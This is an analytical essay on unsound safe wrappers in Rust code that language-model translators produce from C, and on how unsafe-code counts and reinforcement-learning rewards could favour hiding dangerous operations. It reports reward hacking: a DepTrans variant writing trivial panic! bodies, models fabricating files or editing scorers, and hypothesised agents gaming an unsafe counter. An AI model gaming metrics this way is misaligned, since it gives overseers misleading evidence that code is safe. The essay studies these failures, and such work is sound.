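# Unsound safe wrappers in Rust code translated under pressure to eliminate unsafe

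## What a safe Rust function promises and why tests cannot confirm it

Rust is a programming language for software traditionally written in C, such as operating-system kernels, network servers and command-line tools. People move old C code to Rust mainly because its compiler rejects most programs that could corrupt memory in the ways C programs do. Translators, usually systems built on a language model, now do some of that work. Rust's `unsafe` keyword lets a programmer take over certain checks from the compiler, and people often judge translators by how little `unsafe` remains in the output. A translator can reduce that amount by rewriting the code so that the compiler can check it. It can also keep the dangerous operation and put it inside a function that isn't marked `unsafe`. If a caller can then cause a memory error without writing `unsafe`, the function is an unsound safe wrapper.

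Such a function compiles, runs and usually gives the right answers, so the ordinary ways of checking a translation do not find it.

### Memory errors in C and the checks in Rust

A C function that receives an array gets only the address of the first element, not the array's length. C counts from 0, so the last element of a 16-element array is number 15. Code that reads element 16 gets whatever lies next in memory, and code that writes there overwrites it. Related errors include using memory after the program has freed it, freeing the same block twice, reading memory before anything has been stored in it, and data races, in which two threads access the same location at once and at least one of them writes. *Safe Coding* (2025), an article in the magazine *Queue*, traces such vulnerabilities to conditions that the language leaves the developer to ensure, such as that a pointer is valid or an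 index is in range. Whether a condition holds often depends on the whole program, so it can't be checked by reading only the line in question.

These errors are all undefined behaviour (UB), meaning operations for which the language guarantees nothing about the program. Google's *Undefined behavior*, a chapter of a guide to unsafe Rust, describes UB as the compiler's assumption, while it builds the program, that these operations never happen. A crash or a garbage value is only a possible result. The chapter's example is a function that turns a digit character into a number, with a promise in the code that no other character will ever arrive. The compiler may subtract 48 from the character code or keep the code's lowest four bits. Both methods are right for all ten digits. For the letter A, whose code is 65, the first gives 17 and the second gives 1 (Google has 15 here, a mistake in the binary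 arithmetic). A third, equally legitimate version stops the program, and the source code doesn't determine which version will run.

Safe Rust, the part of the language that needs no `unsafe`, prevents these errors with a small set of rules. *UnsafeChecker* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups them under three headings. Every value has one owner, so nothing frees it twice. No reference (a pointer whose validity the compiler tracks) outlives the data it points to. Every access stays within bounds and is properly aligned, meaning that the address is a multiple of a number set by the type. The compiler enforces most of this before the program runs. It usually cannot know an array index in advance, so it turns `a[i]` into a comparison with the length followed by the read. If the index is too large, the program panics, meaning that it stops in a controlled way. Two markers, `Send` and `Sync`,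 identify types that a program may move to another thread or share with it, respectively.

Some correct programs are beyond what the compiler can verify, and some jobs, such as calling a C library or driving hardware, are beyond it in principle. For these a programmer opens an unsafe block. Rust's official textbook lists five operations that become available inside one:

- dereferencing a raw pointer, which is a bare address like a pointer in C
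- calling an unsafe function
- reading or writing a global variable that can change
- implementing an unsafe trait (a trait is a set of methods or properties that a type can claim to have, and Send and Sync are unsafe ones)
- reading a field of a union, a type that keeps several interpretations of the same bytes

All the other checks stay on. The block makes the programmer, instead of the compiler, responsible for those operations, but the code in it isn't necessarily wrong.

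### What the caller owes

Functions are likewise either safe or unsafe. An unsafe function has a condition that its callers must meet and that the compiler cannot check, so its author marks the definition `unsafe` and documents the condition. Callers must use an unsafe block, which the textbook treats as their statement that they have read the condition and met it. A safe function has no such mark, and its callers only have to pass arguments of the right types.

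In Rust, "safe" and `unsafe` refer only to undefined behavior (UB). Microsoft's *Safety Guidelines* for Rust point out that a function which deletes a database is safe in this technical sense, and that programmers shouldn't use `unsafe` to mark dangers of that sort.

Since the compiler doesn't check the operations inside an unsafe block, an author can leave the mark off a function that needs it. Rust's vocabulary for this comes from the official reference. Rust's *Behavior considered undefined* makes the author of unsafe code responsible for every piece of safe code that might interact with it. The code is sound if no safe client whatever can trigger UB through it, and unsound if it "can be misused by safe code to exhibit undefined behavior". Spelled out for a single function *f*:

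> *f* is sound if, for every program *P* that contains no unsafe code of its own and every input *x*, running *P* on *x* never reaches UB through *f*.

Soundness is a claim about every *P* and every *x*, including silly programs and ones nobody has written yet. Microsoft asks for the strictest reading, under which a function is unsound even if UB is only a remote, theoretical possibility that takes weird code to reach. A single *P* and a single *x* are enough to refute the claim. A short program that does this without unsafe code is a witness, and it proves the function unsound however contrived it looks.

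According to the Rust Reference, its list of undefined behaviours is not exhaustive, and Rust has no formal model of what unsafe code may do. Experts disagree about whether some borderline cases count as undefined behaviour, but not about reading past the end of an array.

### A table of sixteen bytes

Take a small piece of C that prints a byte as two hexadecimal digits:

```c
static const char HEX[16] = {'0','1','2','3','4','5','6','7',
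                             '8','9','a','b','c','d','e','f'};

char hex_digit(size_t i) { return HEX[i]; }

void print_byte(unsigned char b) {
    putchar(hex_digit(b >> 4));
    putchar(hex_digit(b & 15));
}
```

`hex_digit` has no check, and in this program it needs none. The only function that calls it passes the upper half of a byte and then the lower half, and half a byte is always a number from 0 to 15. A translator could render the function like this:

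```rust
static HEX: [u8; 16] = *b"0123456789abcdef";

pub fn hex_digit(i: usize) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *HEX.get_unchecked(i) }
}
```

The method `get_unchecked` reads an element without comparing the index to the length, just as C does. It is an unsafe function, hence the block. But `hex_digit` itself has no mark. A thorough tester might now write:

```rust
#[test]
fn all_digits() {
    for i in 0..16 {
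        assert_eq!(hex_digit(i), b"0123456789abcdef"[i]);
    }
}
```

The test passes. It executes every line of the function and tries every index for which the function has a correct answer. And yet this program, which contains no `unsafe` and compiles without complaint, is a witness:

```rust
fn main() {
    println!("{}", hex_digit(16));
}
```

It reads one byte past the table. On a 64-bit machine, `usize` has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and all but sixteen of them cause this out-of-bounds read or a worse one.

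The result of passing index 16 is unpredictable. The program may print an unrelated constant stored after the table, or it may fail somewhere else. In the standard library's source, `get_unchecked` tells the compiler to assume that the index is below the length, and according to the documentation, an out-of-bounds call is undefined behavior even if the result is unused. Suppose a caller looks up the digit and then checks whether `i` was above 15 so that it can report bad input. The compiler may delete that check, because the lookup allows it to assume that `i` is at most 15. The error message then disappears from a function that contains no unsafe code and that reviewers had no reason to suspect.

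There are two ordinary ways to make the function sound. One is to check:

```rust
pub fn hex_digit(i: usize) -> u8 {
    assert!(i < HEX.len());
    unsafe { *HEX.get_unchecked(i) }
}
```

Now index 16 causes a panic, which is a perfectly defined event. (Writing `HEX[i]` has the same effect with no unsafe block at all, and a sensible programmer would write that.) The other way is to keep the unchecked read and admit it:

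```rust
/// # Safety
/// `i` must be less than 16.
pub unsafe fn hex_digit(i: usize) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *HEX.get_unchecked(i) }
}
```

According to heise online's *Programming language*, the 2024 edition of Rust warns when the inner block is missing, even though the block looks redundant. In this version the witness no longer compiles. `print_byte` must wrap each of its two calls in an unsafe block, and the programmer can justify both calls in a comment.

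*Pre-RFC*, a draft Rust safety standard still open for comment, turns the choice between the two into a rule. A function that contains unsafe code may be safe only if it meets all of that code's conditions itself. It must pass any condition it cannot guarantee on to its callers, so a function that guarantees a pointer's validity but not its alignment must still be marked `unsafe` and state the alignment condition. Our first `hex_digit` does neither for its unchecked read. Among the versions that keep that read, it also makes an unsafe count look best.

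### Why a passing test says so little

Tests for a translated program are unlikely to include 16, because they normally come from the original, either as its old test suite or as recorded runs that the new program has to reproduce. The C program never calls `hex_digit(16)`. Even if it were forced to, there would be no right answer to compare with, because the call is UB in C too. A test of the form "same output as before" therefore cannot include the input that separates the sound function from the unsound one.

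If a test makes the call anyway, Rust is now more likely to catch the error. *Announcing Rust 1.78.0* (Rust Release Team, 2024) reports that the standard library had contained checks on the conditions of unsafe functions for years, but they were inactive for most developers because the library normally came precompiled without them. Since that release, the checks follow the user's own settings and are on by default in debug and test builds. `get_unchecked` has such a check, so a test that passes 16 will normally abort with a message about the index. However, the check fires only if a test makes the bad call, and an ordinary release build leaves it out. The Rust Release Team also does not guarantee how much these checks cover.

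A call that causes undefined behavior (UB) may still appear to work. Google's guide lists "If it works, it's sound" among the common misconceptions about UB. A later compiler version, or a harmless edit elsewhere in the program, can change what the same code does. Even Miri, an interpreter that detects UB while a program runs, covers only the particular uses and executions tested, according to its documentation.

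The missing case in `hex_digit` is easy to guess, but in general callers can vary more than a number. Safe code can choose the type that a generic function works on, call methods in an odd order, or start threads. Yin and colleagues distinguish two ways the UB can occur. The unsafe code may perform the forbidden operation itself, as in `hex_digit`. Or it may return normally but give safe code something invalid, such as a reference to freed memory, so that the UB occurs later, in the caller. A test that checks only the function's immediate result will then pass, even though it has already made the call that leads to UB.

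### Unsafe code behind a safe interface is normal

Rust depends on safe functions that contain unsafe blocks, and the block alone is no reason to suspect them. The textbook's example is `split_at_mut`, which divides one run of elements into two parts that the program may modify independently. The compiler rejects a version written only in safe code because it cannot verify that the two mutable references into the same array don't overlap. The real function, which is sound, checks that the dividing point lies within the array and then builds the two parts with unsafe operations.

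`Vec`, Rust's growable array, is the standard case, and it shows why one often cannot judge such code a function at a time. In the simplified version that Rust's *Working with Unsafe* gives (it is a chapter of the official guide to unsafe code), a `Vec` has three private fields: the address of a block of memory, the number of elements stored, and the number that the block has room for. The method `push` adds an element. If the two numbers are equal it first gets a bigger block; then it writes the element after the last one, through a raw pointer and with no further check. Now someone adds this method:

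```rust
fn make_room(&mut self) {
    // grow the capacity
    self.cap += 1;
}
```

The function contains no unsafe code. But after it is called on a full `Vec`, the recorded capacity exceeds the real one, so the next `push` skips the reallocation and writes past the end of the allocated memory. The rest of `Vec`'s code cannot check the capacity field and relies on it being correct.

Privacy keeps this design sound, because only code in the same module (Rust's unit for grouping definitions and controlling who can see them) can access the fields or call `make_room`. Making that method public would make `Vec` unsound, even with the unsafe block in `push` unchanged. The same chapter shows the same effect in a function much like `hex_digit` by changing a `<` to `<=` in the bounds check. The textbook's statement that memory errors must lie within an unsafe block is a fair guide to where the illegal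 access happens, but the mistake that causes it can be in safe code several functions away.

A safe method that dereferences a stored pointer without checking it may still be sound, because the rest of the module may ensure that the pointer is always valid. Microsoft gives an example of this and draws the boundary of soundness at the module. A list of safe functions that contain raw pointers therefore shows a reviewer where to look, but counting every entry as a fault would overstate the number of faults. But C has no keyword for private fields, and if a translation carries over a C structure with every field public, the unsafe code inside it relies on values that any caller can change.

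### What translation adds

The precondition of the C function `hex_digit` is not written down anywhere, and it holds only because `print_byte` always passes half a byte. Better C code states such conditions in a comment, which helps people but not compilers. Tolnay (2019), in *Soundness bugs in Rust libraries*, uses a made-up C function `frob`, whose comment warns that an argument of 10 overwrites memory, and goes through the ways to call it from Rust. One can reject 10 at run time, or define a type with only the permitted values, which adds no run-time overhead because 10 can no longer be expressed. Failing that, one can declare the Rust function unsafe and repeat the warning. Each of these puts the condition in a form that the compiler enforces or at least makes the caller acknowledge. The remaining option, a safe function that forwards any number to C, is unsound.

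In a translated program, the unsafe function is no safer to run than the C original, but it is still marked as having a condition, which the next programmer must consider. The unsound wrapper removes that marking, and its signature implies that any argument is valid, which was never true in C and which no C programmer familiar with the code would have believed.

Tolnay writes that fixing an unsound function may not be urgent if every existing call is correct, as when the only call in a codebase is `frob(0)`. He had examined roughly sixty unsafe blocks in a company codebase of more than 500,000 lines of Rust and found three soundness bugs, plus a fourth in another project, Libra. None of the four involved any actual UB, because all current uses were correct. He is stricter about public libraries, where he regards unsoundness as a huge red flag and expects misuse to become inevitable as the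 number of users grows. Microsoft's guidelines allow no exceptions, so they differ from Tolnay on how soon to repair unsoundness, though not on what it is.

His evidence comes from handwritten code, but it describes freshly translated code rather well. The callers were translated from C along with the functions and still use them as the C code did, so an unsound wrapper may do no harm at first. The harm comes when someone relies on the signatures to edit the program, and being able to do that was a large part of the reason for leaving C.

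Unsound wrappers take four main forms in the cases ahead. In unchecked indexing, a safe function reads or writes at a position the caller supplies without checking it against the length. In lifetime extension, a safe function returns a reference that the compiler treats as valid for longer than the memory exists, so the caller can keep reading the memory after the program has freed it. In byte reinterpretation, a safe function treats the bytes of one type as a value of another, even though they may not be correctly aligned or form a permitted value. For instance, a Rust `bool` must be 0 or 1, and producing any other value is immediately UB. A false Send or Sync claim declares that values of a type can safely be moved or shared between threads when they can't, so entirely safe code can cause a data race.

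## How translators are scored on unsafe code and why hiding it pays

The version of `hex_digit` that is declared `unsafe`, together with its caller, contains the word `unsafe` four times: on the definition, on the block inside it and on the two calls in `print_byte`. The unsound version contains it once. Tests carried over from C give the same results for both versions, but the unsound version scores better on an unsafe count, meaning any measure of how much code is marked `unsafe`.

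There is a fair reason to count unsafe code. C2Rust, the best-known rule-based converter, produces Rust that compiles but keeps C's raw pointers and needs `unsafe` almost everywhere, so a translation with less unsafe code is usually an improvement.

### What the scores count

*Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (Le-Anh, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes RustPrint, a group of language-model agents that plan, write, compile and repair a Rust version of a whole C project. The agents' `unsafe_detect` tool is the most literal counter of unsafe code. It searches every Rust file in a crate (a library or program that Rust compiles as one unit) for the regular expression `\bunsafe\b` and lists the number of matches in each file. The output labels the matches "unsafe block(s)", but the pattern also matches the word on a function definition or in a comment.

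The translating agent has to run this tool after every edit, before it runs the compiler. In the published algorithm, it keeps repairing a crate until the code compiles and the tool finds nothing. The agent's instructions are inconsistent, because one rule forbids the `unsafe` keyword outright and another allows unsafe code where there is no better solution. Neither the tool nor the loop checks whether a function that still contains an unsafe block is sound.

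Le-Anh and colleagues report the share of public functions in the finished translations that callers can use without `unsafe`, and the share of files without unsafe blocks. RustPrint reached 99.41% and 98.47% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and C2Rust scored zero on both. Claude Code, a general coding agent run for comparison, reached 99.09% of functions but only 91.10% of files. That gap would appear if unsafe blocks sat behind safe signatures, whether or not those wrappers were sound. But it would also appear if each affected file had one function in ten marked `unsafe`, so the percentages are weak evidence for either explanation.

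Nitin, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *C2SAFERRUST*, use finer measures. Their system starts from C2Rust's output and has a language model rewrite it in pieces of up to 150 lines. A rewrite stays if the program compiles and passes its tests; after five failed attempts the system restores the old piece. Afterwards they count five things:

- declarations of raw pointers
- dereferences of raw pointers
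- lines inside unsafe blocks, including the whole body of every unsafe function
- type casts inside unsafe blocks
- function calls inside unsafe blocks

Across seven programs from GNU Coreutils, a collection of standard command-line tools such as `cat` and `head`, the number of unsafe lines fell by 24% on average, but by 14% in the functions that the tests reach. Summed across the programs, about two thirds of the unsafe lines that disappeared were in functions that no test executes. Those rewrites may be correct, but little besides the compiler checked them, so the score improved most where there was the least evidence that the code was right. Some functions in the output also lost their `unsafe` mark but still contained an unsafe block.

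In the tested functions of `pwd`, the number of raw pointer declarations rose from 38 to 40, which Nitin and colleagues attribute to their counting method. It counts a pointer if the code first stores it in a named variable, but not if the code passes it directly to a function.

*Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TRAVEL, a system that mostly translates single functions and short programs. The paper reports the share of translated samples that contain unsafe code, called the unsafe rate, and the proportion of unsafe lines within each sample.

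*AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a "soundness constraint" that a translation meets exactly when the Rust compiler accepts it, and concludes that all code outside unsafe blocks is then memory-safe. This doesn't follow if one of the blocks belongs to an unsound function, since the UB may then occur in the caller. The compiler would accept the unsound `hex_digit`, for example. Only 1.19% of the files that AdaTrans produced contained unsafe code, so the exception may matter little for its 104 programming-contest problems.

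### Why a wrapper lowers the counts

In an example with invented numbers, a translated function has 40 lines, and three adjacent lines each read once through a raw pointer. Twenty other functions, each in its own file, each call it once. The translator can mark the function `unsafe`, or leave it unmarked and put an unsafe block around the three lines.

| What is counted | Marked `unsafe` | Without the mark |
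|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of the word, as in RustPrint's tool | 21 | 1 |
| Files that contain `unsafe` | 21 | 1 |
| Public functions that require `unsafe` | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe lines, as in C2SaferRust | 60 | 3 |
| Calls inside unsafe blocks, as in C2SaferRust | 20 | 0 |
| Raw pointer dereferences, as in C2SaferRust | 3 | 3 |
| Functions with unsafe code, as in TRAVEL's unsafe rate | 21 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

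The 21 occurrences of `unsafe` are one on the function's definition and one for each of the twenty calls. The 2024 edition also advises writing an inner block, which would make it 22. The 60 lines are the function's whole body plus the twenty calls. Leaving the function unmarked cuts the line count by 95%, although the compiled program does the same thing.

The number of dereferences doesn't change, since the three reads are still there. A different wrapper lowers that as well:

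```rust
fn view<'a, T>(p: *const T) -> &'a T {
    unsafe { &*p }
}
```

This function turns any raw pointer into a reference with whatever lifetime the caller chooses. If a program calls `view` everywhere it used to dereference a raw pointer, the only dereference left is the one inside `view`. Callers can also store references where they used to store raw pointers, which reduces the number of raw pointer declarations. But safe code can create a null pointer and pass it to `view`, which immediately causes undefined behavior.

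Some scores are harder to lower this way. If the dataset contains only the 40-line function and none of its callers, TRAVEL's unsafe rate is the same for both versions, because a single unsafe block is enough to count as unsafe. RustPrint's loop has a target of zero occurrences, and a wrapper still leaves one. But the tool searches one crate at a time, so an agent could reduce the calling crate's count to zero by moving the wrapper into another crate. This is a weakness in the tool's design, though agents are not known to have exploited it.

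Sound wrappers such as `split_at_mut` get the same benefit, and a count ought to improve when a translator writes one. But none of these counts distinguishes a sound wrapper from an unsound one.

### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model produces translations, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded translations more likely. It therefore matters whether the reward includes an unsafe count, because the count would then directly affect the model, unlike a score that appears only in a results table.

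TRAVEL's does not. To get tests, Luo and colleagues have a language model write five inputs for each C function and record what the C program does with them. For a Rust translation *R*, the reward is then:

```text
r_exec(R) = -1                 if R does not compile
            -1                 if R passes no test
            n_pass / n_total   otherwise

r = 0.5 · r_exec(R) + 0.5 · r_reason(C, P, R)
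```

Here *C* is the original code and *P* is the model's written reasoning. A second model, which assigns `r_reason`, learned to predict how promising a line of reasoning is. Its training data came from a search that gave a complete translation +1 if it passed every test and −1 otherwise, so this half of the reward also depends on tests. The search was guided by safety rules, such as replacing C's `malloc` with Rust's owned types and preferring references to raw pointers. These rules shape the training examples, but breaking one carries no penalty by itself.

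DepTrans, a translator for functions within larger projects, uses a different formula. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, define it as

```text
R = α · R_comp + β · R_align,   with α = β = 1

R_comp  = 1 / (1 + N_err)
R_align = share of unit tests passed, if the sample has tests
          CodeBLEU score, otherwise
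```

`N_err` is the number of compiler errors, so the first term is 1 for a translation that compiles and 1/2 for one with a single error. CodeBLEU measures how closely the code resembles a reference translation.

Neither formula has a term for unsafe code. Both systems reward compiling and passing tests, and their remaining terms reward promising reasoning or resemblance to a reference. Unsafe code is at most reported afterwards. If versions of a function with and without the `unsafe` marker both compile and pass the same tests, they receive the same execution reward, so that reward does not push a model towards hiding the danger or marking it.

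The reported unsafe rates fit that reading. Luo and colleagues credit TRAVEL with reducing the rate by about 13 percentage points on average on functions from Huawei and the Linux kernel, but that average includes comparisons with models that were only prompted. To judge the effect of the reward, it is better to compare each model after reinforcement learning with the same model after only ordinary fine-tuning on example translations. In those six comparisons (three models, two sets of functions), the rate fell three times and rose three times. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, it rose from 10% to 19% on Huawei's functions and fell from 27.1% to 24.3% on the kernel's. The rate also counts sound and unsound blocks alike, so these figures wouldn't show a change in unsound wrappers.

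A short search of preprints found no translator trained with an explicit penalty for `unsafe`. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the search didn't cover the wider web and companies don't have to publish their rewards. The closest related work is *PurpCode* (2025), which trains models to write secure code in general. Its first reward gave full marks to any answer that broke no rule, and models learned to leave out code, since an answer without code is always secure. *PurpCode* then changed the reward for secure coding tasks, giving full marks only to answers containing secure code and 0.8 to refusals without code.

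### A penalty worked through

Suppose someone did add a penalty. The following reward is invented, but it is about the simplest one possible:

> reward = share of tests passed − 0.01 × occurrences of `unsafe`

Suppose again that a function has 20 callers, and that it receives a pointer without a length, so no quick check can make it sound. There are three candidate translations. The first leaves the function marked `unsafe`, passes every test, and has 21 occurrences of `unsafe`. The second uses an unsound safe wrapper, passes every test, and has one occurrence. The third is sound and has no unsafe code, because it replaces the pointer with a type that includes its length. This requires changing all the callers, and a mistake in the rewrite makes it fail one test in ten.

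Both TRAVEL and DepTrans train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each piece of C code, GRPO draws a group of translations from the model (eight at a time in TRAVEL), scores them and compares each with its own group:

> advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then raises the probability of translations with a positive advantage and lowers that of translations with a negative one. In full, GRPO maximises the average, over the training examples, of

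```text
(1/G) · Σ_k [ min( ρ_k · A_k , clip(ρ_k, 1-ε, 1+ε) · A_k ) - β · KL ]
```

where *G* is the size of the group, `A_k` is the advantage of translation *k*, and `ρ_k` is that translation's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The clipping limits how far one update can go. The KL term (whose β is unrelated to the weight in DepTrans's reward) holds the model near its state before reinforcement learning. The reward enters only through the advantage.

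For the three candidates, the mean reward is 0.893 and the standard deviation 0.082:

| Candidate | Tests passed | Occurrences | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest unsafe function | 100% | 21 | 0.79 | −1.26 |
| Unsound wrapper | 100% | 1 | 0.99 | +1.18 |
| Sound rewrite with a bug | 90% | 0 | 0.90 | +0.08 |

Training on this group makes the unsound wrapper more likely and the honestly labeled function less likely. It barely reinforces the rewrite, though a competent programmer could probably finish it in an afternoon.

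Making the penalty smaller doesn't weaken the incentive to choose the wrapper when nothing else distinguishes the candidates. Suppose the penalty is *λ* per occurrence and the group contains only the honest function and the wrapper. Their rewards are 1 − 21*λ* and 1 − *λ*, with a mean of 1 − 11*λ* and a standard deviation of 10*λ*. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels *λ*, so the advantages are −1 and +1 for any positive *λ*.

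Raising the penalty above 0.1 per occurrence makes the buggy rewrite score higher than the wrapper. But even at 0.1, the honest function scores −1.1, which is worse than the 0 scored by a program that contains no unsafe code and fails every test.

Without a penalty, the honest function and the wrapper both get 1 and the rewrite gets 0.9, which gives advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. So a reward based only on tests neither encourages nor discourages hiding the danger, but it gives an almost finished safe rewrite a large negative advantage.

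The example depends on having no easy sound version, but `hex_digit` has one. `HEX[i]` passes all the tests without the word `unsafe` and would score 1.00, higher than every other version, so the penalty works as intended here. Adding an `assert!` to the unchecked version also makes it sound, but it scores 0.99, the same as without the check. The incentive to hide `unsafe` is strongest where making the code safe requires real redesign, which is common in C programs that pass pointers around.

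### Gaming, selection or plain error

An unsound wrapper in a translation isn't enough to tell why it was written. A model may recognise that the count matters and write the wrapper to improve it, which would be deliberate gaming. RustPrint's agents at least have the information they would need to do this, since their instructions describe the tool and tell them to run it.

Training can reinforce wrappers even if the model doesn't recognize that they improve its score. If it occasionally writes them, for whatever reason, and they keep scoring well, it will write more of them. Wrappers can also become more common without any training, when a system generates several translations and keeps the one with the lowest `unsafe` count.

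Simple error may be the most ordinary explanation. C has no way to mark a function as unsafe, so a translator that copies a C signature directly writes a Rust function without that mark. The compiler then rejects the pointer read inside the function, and wrapping that line in an unsafe block removes the error. Liu and colleagues describe models adding unsafe blocks when the compiler rejects their code, and blame the amount of unsafe code in the training data. They also mention `Box::leak`, a standard library function that avoids some lifetime errors by never freeing the memory. This wastes memory but is sound, and it doesn't add to any count of unsafe code.

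The three explanations for unsound wrappers lead to different predictions. If the wrappers are plain errors, they should be about as common when nobody counts `unsafe`. If training selects for them, they should become more common as training with an `unsafe` penalty continues, even if the model is never told about the count. If the model is deliberately gaming the count, telling it about the count should make them more common without further training. No published experiment appears to have measured unsound wrappers under these conditions, so the claim that penalizing `unsafe` would produce more of them is an inference.

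An experiment by Feng and colleagues gives this inference some support. They trained a version of DepTrans with only the compilation term in its reward. Its translations compiled 97.9% of the time and were correct 0.0% of the time, because the model had learned to write trivial function bodies such as `panic!`, which stops the program and compiles whatever type the function is meant to return. With tests in the reward, 60.7% compiled and 43.5% were correct. So models trained by reinforcement learning for C-to-Rust translation do learn to exploit gaps in the reward. Tests catch `panic!` because a program that stops immediately gives wrong outputs, but they would not catch an unsound wrapper, because its outputs are right.

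Evidence from other kinds of work supports the same conclusion, with caveats. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models, none newer than 2025, on multi-step tasks in data processing, log analysis and code optimisation. Depending on the model, they took shortcuts, such as fabricating an intermediate file or editing the code that scored them, in 0% to 13.9% of runs. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same base model but relied on reinforcement learning. Because the two differ in their whole later training, Thaman treats the comparison as observational and doesn't attribute the gap to reinforcement learning alone.

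When models showed their reasoning, they explicitly justified 72% of their shortcuts, often as a sensible way to save time. Reading a translator's reasoning might therefore expose some deliberate gaming, but finding none would be only weak evidence that none occurred. Thaman also made the tasks harder while leaving the same shortcuts open, and the shortcut rate rose for all 13 models, including the two that had taken none before (to 1.8% and 1.2%). If this carries over to translation, unsound wrappers should cluster in the pointer-heavy functions that are hardest to rewrite safely.

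## Coreutils functions that lost their unsafe mark

The clearest published examples of unsound wrappers in translated C come from C2SaferRust's version of GNU Coreutils. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (Tadesse, Nitin et al., 2026) compares four Rust versions of `cat`, `head`, `pwd`, `split`, `tail`, `truncate` and `uniq`. C2Rust produced one and C2SaferRust another. TranslationGym produced the third by giving a language model one C function at a time, without starting from C2Rust's output. The fourth is a rewrite by experienced Rust programmers. Nitin also built C2SaferRust and TranslationGym, two of the tools the paper criticises.

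Tadesse and colleagues looked for problems in three ways. Clippy, Rust's standard linter, had 803 fixed rules, called lints, for finding suspicious patterns in source code. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, processed the code in chunks and listed possible problems. The team sorted the warnings into 18 categories, including memory safety, and two of the researchers then compared selected functions by hand.

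GPT-4o flagged the most memory-safety warnings per thousand lines in the C2Rust and C2SaferRust versions, fewer in TranslationGym's, and the fewest in the human version. With all categories combined, C2SaferRust's warnings did not differ significantly from C2Rust's (p = 0.35 with Clippy, 0.93 with GPT-4o), even though C2SaferRust had removed about a quarter of the unsafe lines.

I wouldn't lean on these rates, and Tadesse and colleagues themselves warn that warnings aren't defects.

 

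The paper gives no error rate for GPT-4o's warnings, and dividing the number of warnings by length favours long translations. `pwd` is 5,733 lines long in C2SaferRust's version and 163 in the human one, so a single fault would count as 0.17 per thousand lines in the first and 6.1 in the second. The functions examined by hand are better evidence because anyone can check them. But Tadesse and colleagues chose them to cover many kinds of warning and did not count how many functions had lost their `unsafe` mark, so the examples prove that translators drop the mark but not how often.

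### `dot_or_dotdot`

A Unix directory lists itself as `.` and its parent as `..`. The function `dot_or_dotdot` recognises these two names, with or without a slash and more text after them. C2Rust's version, condensed here, follows the C closely:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" fn dot_or_dotdot(file_name: *const c_char) -> bool {
    if *file_name.offset(0) != b'.' as c_char { return false; }
    let next = if *file_name.offset(1) == b'.' as c_char { 2 } else { 1 };
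    let sep = *file_name.offset(next);
    sep == 0 || sep == b'/' as c_char
}
```

C2SaferRust's version begins like this:

```rust
fn dot_or_dotdot(file_name: *const c_char) -> bool {
    let c_str = unsafe { CStr::from_ptr(file_name) };
    let name = c_str.to_string_lossy();
    // ... examines the characters of `name`
}
```

The parameter is the same raw pointer, but the function has lost its `unsafe` mark. `CStr` is Rust's type for a view of a C string, which is a run of bytes ending in a zero. Rust's documentation lists `from_ptr` as an unsafe constructor, because it has to trust that the address leads to such a string. This is the same fault as in `hex_digit`, with an address in place of an index, and the witness is just as short:

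```rust
fn main() {
    dot_or_dotdot(std::ptr::null());
}
```

Safe code can create a null pointer and pass it to the function, because the signature doesn't mark the function `unsafe`. `from_ptr` then tries to read a string at address zero, which is undefined behavior.

A null check would stop this witness but wouldn't make the function sound. Safe code can also create a C string, take its address, free the string and pass the old address. In *Clippy::not_unsafe_ptr_arg_deref troubles*, a thread on Rust's user forum, a programmer asks whether a method that checks for null makes such an access safe. The answer is no, because the pointer must also be valid, and a function that receives only an address can't check whether it is.

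The rewrite also requires more of its callers than the original. C2Rust's version reads at most three bytes, and only one if the first isn't a dot. `from_ptr` keeps reading until it finds a zero byte. Passing a pointer to a single letter `a` with no zero byte after it is fine for the unsafe function but causes undefined behavior in the supposedly safe one.

The program's tests don't reveal any of this. *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the same seven programs and describes the tests as 63 shell scripts, which reach 314 of the 1,210 functions. A shell script runs a whole program and compares its output with the C program's, so it cannot call `dot_or_dotdot` directly. The file names that reach the function in normal use are proper C strings.

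Since the function is private, the witness must be in the same module. If all the existing code there passes valid strings, nobody outside the module can exploit the missing `unsafe` mark.

### `set_program_name`

The second function is public and has more wrong with it. GNU programs call `set_program_name` at startup with `argv0`, the name under which the user ran the program, so that error messages can begin with it. Programs under development may run from a hidden directory called `.libs` with `lt-` in front of their names, and the C function removes both. C2SaferRust's version, again condensed, is:

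```rust
pub fn set_program_name(argv0: *const c_char) {
    let text = unsafe { CStr::from_ptr(argv0) }.to_string_lossy();
    let last = /* what follows the last '/' in text, or all of text */;
    if last.len() >= 7 && last.ends_with("/.libs/") {
        let base = &last[7..];
        // ... stores base.as_ptr() in global variables
    } else {
        unsafe {
            program_name = argv0 as *mut c_char;
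            program_invocation_name = argv0 as *mut c_char;
        }
    }
}
```

A null pointer also shows that this function is unsound. The function also keeps the pointer after it returns, so a caller can pass a valid string and free it later, and printing the next error message will then read freed memory. Normal runs avoid this because the operating system keeps `argv0` available for as long as the program runs.

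The writes to global variables cause another problem, even when every string is valid and lasts forever:

```rust
fn main() {
    let t = std::thread::spawn(|| set_program_name(c"cat".as_ptr()));
    set_program_name(c"head".as_ptr());
    t.join().unwrap();
}
```

Two threads write to `program_name` without synchronization, which is a data race. Replacing the raw pointer with a checked string type would not fix it.

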